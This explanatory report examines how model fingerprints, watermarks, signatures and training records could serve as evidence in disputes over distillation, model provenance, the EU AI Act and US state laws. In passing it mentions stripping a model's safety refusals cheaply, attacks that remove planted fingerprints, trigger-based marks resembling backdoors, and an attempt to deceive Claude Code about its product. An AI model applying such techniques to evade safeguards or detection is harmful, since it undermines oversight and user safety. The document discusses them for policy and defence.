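To prove a breach, the provider has to link the account that bought the answers, the company behind the account, and the model that the company trained. The provider's logs record the account, and payment details may identify the company, but neither shows what happened to the answers afterwards. An inherited watermark can link the answers to the model, especially if each suspicious account has its own key.

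A watermark would not help against a developer who found the answers on the web, because that developer never accepted the provider's terms. Even a customer who accepted them might argue that federal copyright law overrides the promise, as the Second Circuit held in the Genius case. In 2024 a federal judge in California reached a similar result when the social network X sued a company for collecting and selling public posts. A provider would answer that the promise restricts competition rather than copying. That difference is real, but training on an answer involves copying it, and courts have not settled whether the promise is enforceable.

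### What the September 2026 advisory shows

The most detailed public accusation of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

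The agencies describe evidence from accounts and traffic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Much of the traffic passed through "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access cheaply and hide the user's identity. MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. Neither the agencies' description of each company nor SecureWorld's summary mentions any test of the accused companies' models, including a fingerprint test.

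Traffic is good evidence of who bought answers, at least when the accounts share payment details, but it is weaker evidence of what those answers trained. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, released that January. DeepSeek may have used their answers for later versions of V3. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may run on their own computers because OpenAI published it under Apache 2.0. Using that model would not by itself breach the terms of an American service.

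The advisory is meant to warn companies and recommend defences, so the agencies did not have to meet a court's standard of proof. They may also hold evidence they cannot publish. According to SecureWorld, the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the activity but present no direct evidence that it directed it. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that when the White House made a similar accusation earlier in the year, China's foreign ministry called it groundless.

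Providers find it hard to detect distillation from a single account because the traffic can be spread across many. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated 16 million exchanges. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which is modest for a business customer. The agencies therefore want providers to share information about suspicious accounts. They also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. A provider could add a keyed watermark at the same time, which would give it evidence from the suspect's model to use alongside the logs.

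Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, and presented this as a sign of the scale of distillation. As with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, this behavior could have come from web pages.

The quality of such evidence matters because sanctions can follow without a trial. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries, then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to add a company to that list. A fingerprint match could easily count as one of those facts, even if its error rate would be too high for a court.

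### Buyers who want to know the base model

Customers and government buyers may want to know which model a product uses even if nobody has broken a licence. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They compared the risk to that of Huawei's network equipment, which the US spent billions of dollars removing, and warned that models are harder to trace because people can download, adapt and rename them without disclosing their origin.

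Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing a model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months. Both companies knew which models they were using, and the committees found out by asking them. Cursor's customers were in a different position, because the Chinese base model of Composer 2 became public only after an outside developer identified it.

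According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's twelve recommendations include a provenance standard, an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's components, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work. A supplier would presumably have to certify that its product complied. A fingerprint could help show that the certificate was false, but the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, also requires proof that the supplier knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That proof would come from the supplier's emails and engineering records.

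A ban would also need a definition of a Chinese-developed model. Some of the Nemotron models published by the American company Nvidia started from Qwen's weights. Others started from Nvidia's own weights, but Nvidia may have trained them partly on text generated by Qwen. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these relationships remain detectable. The team came from the networking company Cisco and from VAIL, which fingerprints models by their behaviour.

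They used Cisco's method, which compares weights, and VAIL's, which runs each model on fixed text and summarises how its output scores respond. For each Nemotron model, they found its nearest neighbours in a catalogue (15 of 183 other models for Cisco and 100 of 1,158 for VAIL) and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. The table gives the average share, with the range for individual models in brackets.

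| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen neighbours, Cisco | Qwen neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Meta's Llama | 0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry under both methods, and chance would produce such a clear order less than once in 10,000 times. Nvidia's own models are no closer to Qwen than expected when compared by weights, but somewhat closer when compared by behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest this could come from training on Qwen's text, though they can't rule out differences between the catalogues and methods as the cause.

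Judging by the ranges, a neighbour count would be a poor way to classify a single model. Under Cisco's method, the models that started from Qwen and those that started from Nvidia's weights have the same range. Under VAIL's, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. Part of the reason may be that some of the neighbours are other Nemotron models built from Qwen, which count as Nvidia's. A buyer would do better to compare the suspect model directly with each possible parent.

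Cisco's free toolkit can compare two given models or search a database of about 150 base models for likely relatives, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The final score excludes the tokenizer because unrelated models, such as StableLM and Pythia, can share one, which would produce false matches. The toolkit needs the weights, so it can't test a hosted product like Cursor unless the supplier cooperates.

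Cisco's definition of provenance requires official documents that name the parent model, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis, so a high similarity score alone is not enough. The definition counts formal distillation as a link but not training on text generated by another model. A Nemotron model trained only on Qwen's text would therefore have no Qwen provenance, though a legislator worried about inherited bias might want the definition to cover such a model.

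Chang and colleagues argue that the right evidence depends on what a buyer fears. A buyer worried that a Chinese company could read customers' data or switch the product off needs to know who hosts the model and who can update it. Having trained a Qwen model does not by itself give Alibaba access when the model runs on Airbnb's American servers. If the buyer is worried about a hidden flaw in the weights, the model's ancestry is relevant even when an American company published the final version, but the buyer still has to test for the flaw. A country label remains useful for identifying the responsible developer and the jurisdiction, as Cisco acknowledges.

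### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it and summarise its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, PYMNTS reports. The Commission could begin enforcing providers' duties on 2 August 2026.

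The guidelines also give a numerical indicator. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier will generally count as a provider if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}>\frac{1}{3}$$

According to Freshfields, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company whose modification does reach it is responsible only for that modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises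 companies to keep a running total of the compute they use, because several small changes might together reach the threshold.

A fingerprint can't measure this ratio. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens. For models of the same size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold would be about 670 billion tokens. Code Llama is below it, with 500 billion tokens of further training (25% of the original amount), and Llemma is above it, with 700 billion (35%). Yet their weights have almost the same cosine similarity to Llama 2 7B (0.53 and 0.51), and TrFP gives both a score of 1.00. The pruned Sheared-Llama models had far less further training than these two, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.03. Llama 2 7B is slightly too small to count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, but the problem would be the same for larger models.

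The comparison also doesn't show who did the training. Llemma's developers started from Code Llama and added 200 billion tokens, 8% of the 2.5 trillion used to train Code Llama and its base. Similar weights could come from one company that did all the further training or from two that each did part of it. The Act also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, some of which may leave no trace in the weights.

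A regulator would therefore need training logs, invoices for computing power and a consistent method of counting that power, which the European Commission (2025) sets out in an annex. A fingerprint could still show which model the company started from, and so which original compute figure to use. It could also be evidence against a company's claim that it trained its model from scratch.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

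California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a developer to name the model it built on. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. These frontier developers must publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of their model. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because only the computing power it used itself counts toward the threshold. AB 2013, California's law on training data, does cover companies that substantially modify a generative AI system. It requires a summary of the datasets and a statement of whether the developer used synthetic data, but not a list of parent models.

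The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so companies would need to check the amended text before relying on that clause. To enforce such a rule, a regulator could use an inherited watermark as evidence of distillation but would also need financial records to prove its cost.

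### What origin does not show

A model's origin doesn't identify the person who used it. The House committees report that an attacker breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so even a conclusive fingerprint match would leave investigators with many suspects. They would have to find the attacker through network records, payments and seized computers.

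Knowing a model's origin does not establish who caused a harm. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, and a fingerprint shows that it descends from Llama. The fault could lie in Meta's training, the chatbot company's fine-tuning, its system prompt or a document the chatbot retrieved. An injured patient would need the exact version of the model, the logs of the conversation and tests that compare the chatbot with its base model. If the base model gives the same advice under the same conditions, the case against Meta becomes stronger.

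Knowing a model's ancestry is most useful after someone has found a flaw in it. In Digital Today's *Cisco releases open-source tool to verify origins of third-party AI models*, Cisco explains that a company can't tell which of its other models a problem affects if it doesn't know where its models came from. A fingerprint could identify related models to test, but the tests would still be necessary because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some of those models.

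Safety training can also disappear while the fingerprint remains. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how testers reduced refusals in a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Natural fingerprints survive far heavier training than this, so a test would probably match the unsafe version to the original with as much confidence as before. A company that advertises its product as "based on" a carefully tested model therefore has not shown how the product will respond to a harmful request.

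### Signatures, disclosures, training records and logs

Answering most of these legal questions requires a record of what people did, and those people can often produce one. A publisher can compute a hash of its weight file and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a downloaded file is exactly the one the publisher released. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches after fine-tuning. The fine-tuner can sign a new statement containing the hashes of both the parent file and the fine-tuned file. If each later developer does the same, the statements form a chain back to the base model.

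| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | That a file is unaltered and who signed it | Someone hiding a model's origin won't sign a true statement |
| Bill of materials | Parent models, datasets, teachers and licences | It depends on the supplier's honesty |
| Training records | How a developer made a model and how much computing it used | They are private, bulky and possible to falsify |
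| Access logs | Which account sent which queries | They do not show what happened to the answers |
| Fingerprint | That two models are probably related | It does not show who acted, when or with what permission |

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that models on public repositories often lack basic information, including their licence and how the developer reused an earlier model. Their title suggests that fingerprints could help fill in these missing records, a use that involves no accusation.

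A bill of materials would collect this information in a standard form. Chang and colleagues would have it list base models, merges, major datasets, the models that generated synthetic data, and everyone who can access or update the product after release. Several of these items, such as update access, have no effect on the weights, so no fingerprint could reveal them.

Training records can be harder to fake than a written disclosure. A developer that saves its weights at regular intervals can let an examiner repeat a short stretch of training and check that it leads from one saved version to the next. In related work, Shang, Li and colleagues look for evidence of descent in the path that fine-tuning takes (*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*). With saved versions, two of the Llama3-V students could have checked their colleague's work.

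A customer of a hosted service can't check a model's signature, because the weights stay on the supplier's computers. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software and files they have loaded, which would let the customer confirm that the service runs a particular signed model. Without such hardware, the customer has to rely on the supplier's claims, an auditor or a black-box fingerprint test.

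### Whether to require fingerprints

The best argument for making fingerprints compulsory is that records are least reliable when a developer has a reason to hide something. A signature chain ends as soon as one person removes it, whereas a mark in the weights passes to every later model until someone removes it. A mark in a widely used base model would also survive merging between its descendants. Fingerprinting can take few resources, since planting a few trigger-response pairs is quick and a natural fingerprint needs little storage.

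Open-weight publishers would bear more of the burden than closed ones. They release models for free and often have small teams, yet their marks have to survive whatever changes thousands of strangers make to the models. Some planted marks also reduce quality, as iSeal's did in Mistral 7B. Users who distrust hidden triggers might avoid a marked model, since they could not easily tell a harmless fingerprint from a backdoor. The rule would mostly catch people who weren't trying to evade it, because Nasery and colleagues defeated nearly every planted scheme they attacked without much loss of quality.

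False accusations would be a larger problem under a compulsory scheme than in a private dispute. A regulator would probably scan whole repositories, and even a low false-match rate could then flag hundreds of innocent developers. A hobbyist or a small company may lack the money to dispute a match, and a repository might remove the model before anyone had checked the result.

Secret tests make it harder to answer an accusation. Planted pairs lose their value once public, so a regulator would want to withhold them, but the accused developer needs to know whether the queries were fair and how often unrelated models match. American federal courts ask similar questions before they admit expert evidence, including whether others can test the method and whether it has a known error rate. The same conflict arose over DNA analysis software in *State v. Pickett* (2021), where a New Jersey appeal court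 ordered prosecutors to let a defence expert examine the source code under a confidentiality order. A judge could do the same with fingerprint queries, and could have both sides' experts run them on models of known origin.

A narrower rule would avoid many of these objections. Large developers could deposit a natural fingerprint of each base model with a regulator and name the parent models of any model they sell. The fingerprint would not require changes to the model or secret queries, and an accused developer could repeat the comparison with published software. A match that contradicted a developer's disclosure would give the regulator grounds to ask for training records, but not to impose a penalty. To check that the deposit for a private service was genuine, the regulator would still have to inspect the weights or rely on secure hardware.
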